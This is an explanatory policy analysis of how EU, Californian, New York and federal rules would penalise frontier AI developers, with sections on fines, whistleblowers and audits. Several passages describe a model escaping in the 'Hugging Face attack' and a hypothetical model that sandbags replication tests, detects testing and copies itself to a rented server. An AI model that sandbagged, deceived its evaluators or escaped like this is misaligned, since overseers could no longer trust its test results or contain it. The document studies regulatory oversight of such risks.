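Whether a company can use the Act's exemption for work before release may depend on the model. If the model was already on sale in the EU when it attacked someone, the company would struggle to use the exemption. A prototype that the company later sells is a harder case, but the company must assess the finished model and could hardly leave an earlier escape out of that assessment. The Act is weakest on models that the company never intends to sell, even though they could do just as much damage.

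Companies that signed the Code of Practice promised to manage risks during development too. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If a court decided that the Act did not cover unreleased models, this part of the Code would be much harder to enforce.

The Hugging Face attack took place about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before that date. The Commission might do better to examine OpenAI's later conduct, including whether its current risk assessments take the attack into account.

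### What American authorities can punish

SB 53 attaches penalties to four kinds of conduct by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

The California Legislature set penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a hospital attacked by an escaped model would have to rely on another law.

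SB 53 also places duties on smaller developers, but its penalty section does not mention them. A start-up whose model hid an escape might have to report it, yet SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also describes the penalties as applying to large developers.

SB 53 does not let officials inspect a model, so they depend heavily on people inside the company. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

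An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This protection is fairly strong but covers few people. Contractors who test models may be among the first to notice deceptive behavior, but legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

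New York's penalties are slightly higher. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Federal officials have to use more general powers. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a company had exaggerated how well it contained its models. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

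Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry that month into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. The Senate cannot impose a fine through an inquiry, but regulators or legislators can later use any evidence it uncovers.

### Three different breaches

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU's Code and must also comply with SB 53. It plans to promise in its framework not to release a model that completes more than 30 of 50 self-replication tasks. Three things could go wrong. The developer might never publish the framework. It might publish it, find that a model completes 35 tasks, and release the model anyway. Or it might keep its promise and release a model that completed only 20 tasks, but the model scored that low because it was sandbagging, and it later copies itself to a rented server.

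| What happens | California's SB 53 | EU rules for model providers |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not publish its framework | Up to $1 million | No general duty to publish it in full, but failing to give the AI Office information it requests can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| It breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million | Up to 3%, if the Commission shows that the company also failed in its duties under the Act |
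| Its model deceives the testers and escapes | No penalty for the escape itself; up to $1 million for failing to report it, if it was reportable | Up to 3%, if the company was at least negligent; the Commission can also seek the model's withdrawal |

The third breach is the most dangerous and the hardest to punish. In the EU, the result would depend largely on how the company had tested the model. The Commission could reasonably call the company negligent if it had made little effort to bring out the model's full ability, but a company that had met the Code's testing standards would have a good defence, even though its model escaped.

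The highest EU fines are for a different kind of deception. A company that breaks the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The provider of a chatbot that tricks a retired man into losing his savings could therefore be fined more than twice as much as the provider of a model that deceives its testers and copies itself. This is defensible because the first case has a clear victim and a clear prohibition, but it means the fines do not reflect how much damage an escaped model could do.

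### What the fines mean for a company with $20 billion in turnover

For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fines would be:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU, duties of model providers | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
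| EU, banned practices | $1.4 billion | 7% | 26 days |

Suppose the company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests that its framework requires. A $1 million fine would not make this unprofitable, even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would make it unprofitable if the chance of being fined were above about 8% (50 ÷ 600). If the company expected a fine of only $60 million, the chance would have to be above about 83%.

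SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, which could change the maximum penalty. If the attorney general persuaded a court to treat each day of a breach as a separate violation, the maximum after a year would be $365 million. A court might equally decide that releasing one model in breach of the framework was a single violation.

Earlier proposals in California had higher penalties. Legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

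Losing access to a market can cost more than any of these fines. If the company made a fifth of its sales in the EU and the Commission kept its models off the market for three months, the company would lose about $1 billion in sales. SB 53 includes no comparable power. A Californian penalty would embarrass the company, and customers or investors might react to it, but a company that expected to be first to release an important model could decide to accept that risk.

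### Who audits the developers

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year, but SB 53 dropped this requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give what the California Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final version of SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

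Illinois requires independent yearly audits starting in 2028. If a developer there then released a model that had completed 35 tasks, despite a limit of 30, an auditor would review the decision as well as the developer's own managers.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety measures. In an early version, certification would have given a developer a defence if someone sued over harm its AI had caused. AB 1405 proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before performing audits required by state law, and a way for the public to report misconduct by registered auditors.

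A register of auditors could help officials exclude any who had approved false results. It would not show whether the remaining auditors were good at detecting deception unless the state also tested their skills.

Independence is difficult too, because the companies under audit usually choose and pay the auditors. The EU has stricter rules for experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts in the previous 12 months with any provider, including competitors of the company whose model is being evaluated, but it can still appoint an expert who has. A ban might rule out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since they often gained their experience by working with the developers.

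### Are audits useful while the tests are immature?

The main objection to audits is that they could make a bad test look reliable. Suppose a model completes only 20 of 50 replication tasks because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. An auditor who repeats the same test may also get 20 and confirm the result. The public would then have two wrong reports that agree, and the company might have less reason to keep investigating.

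Mandatory audits could also entrench weak methods. If auditors all checked the same 50 tasks, developers would have an incentive to do well on those tasks instead of looking for new dangers. Audits that require deep access to a model create another way for someone to steal its weights.

Auditors can find many problems without a perfect test. Suppose a company runs its replication test four times, the model scores 38%, 44%, 52% and 58%, and the company publishes only the first score. An auditor with access to the records would discover the other three, including two above the company's limit of 50%, even if the test were a poor measure of replication. Auditors can also check whether the company tested the version it released, and whether managers ignored concerns from staff.

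Waiting for mature tests also has drawbacks. Auditors learn partly by doing audits, and regulators cannot easily compare methods that nobody outside the companies has examined. If legislators waited until researchers could reliably detect sandbagging, much simpler claims by developers might go unchecked for years.

There is therefore a stronger case for auditing what a company did than for certifying that its model is safe. Illinois's law is closer to auditing conduct, because its auditors check compliance. The early version of SB 813 was riskier because a developer could have used a certificate as a defence in court even if the tests behind it had missed a deceptive model. A state that wants to give certified developers legal protection could at least withdraw it when a company knew, or should have known, that its model could tell when it was being tested.
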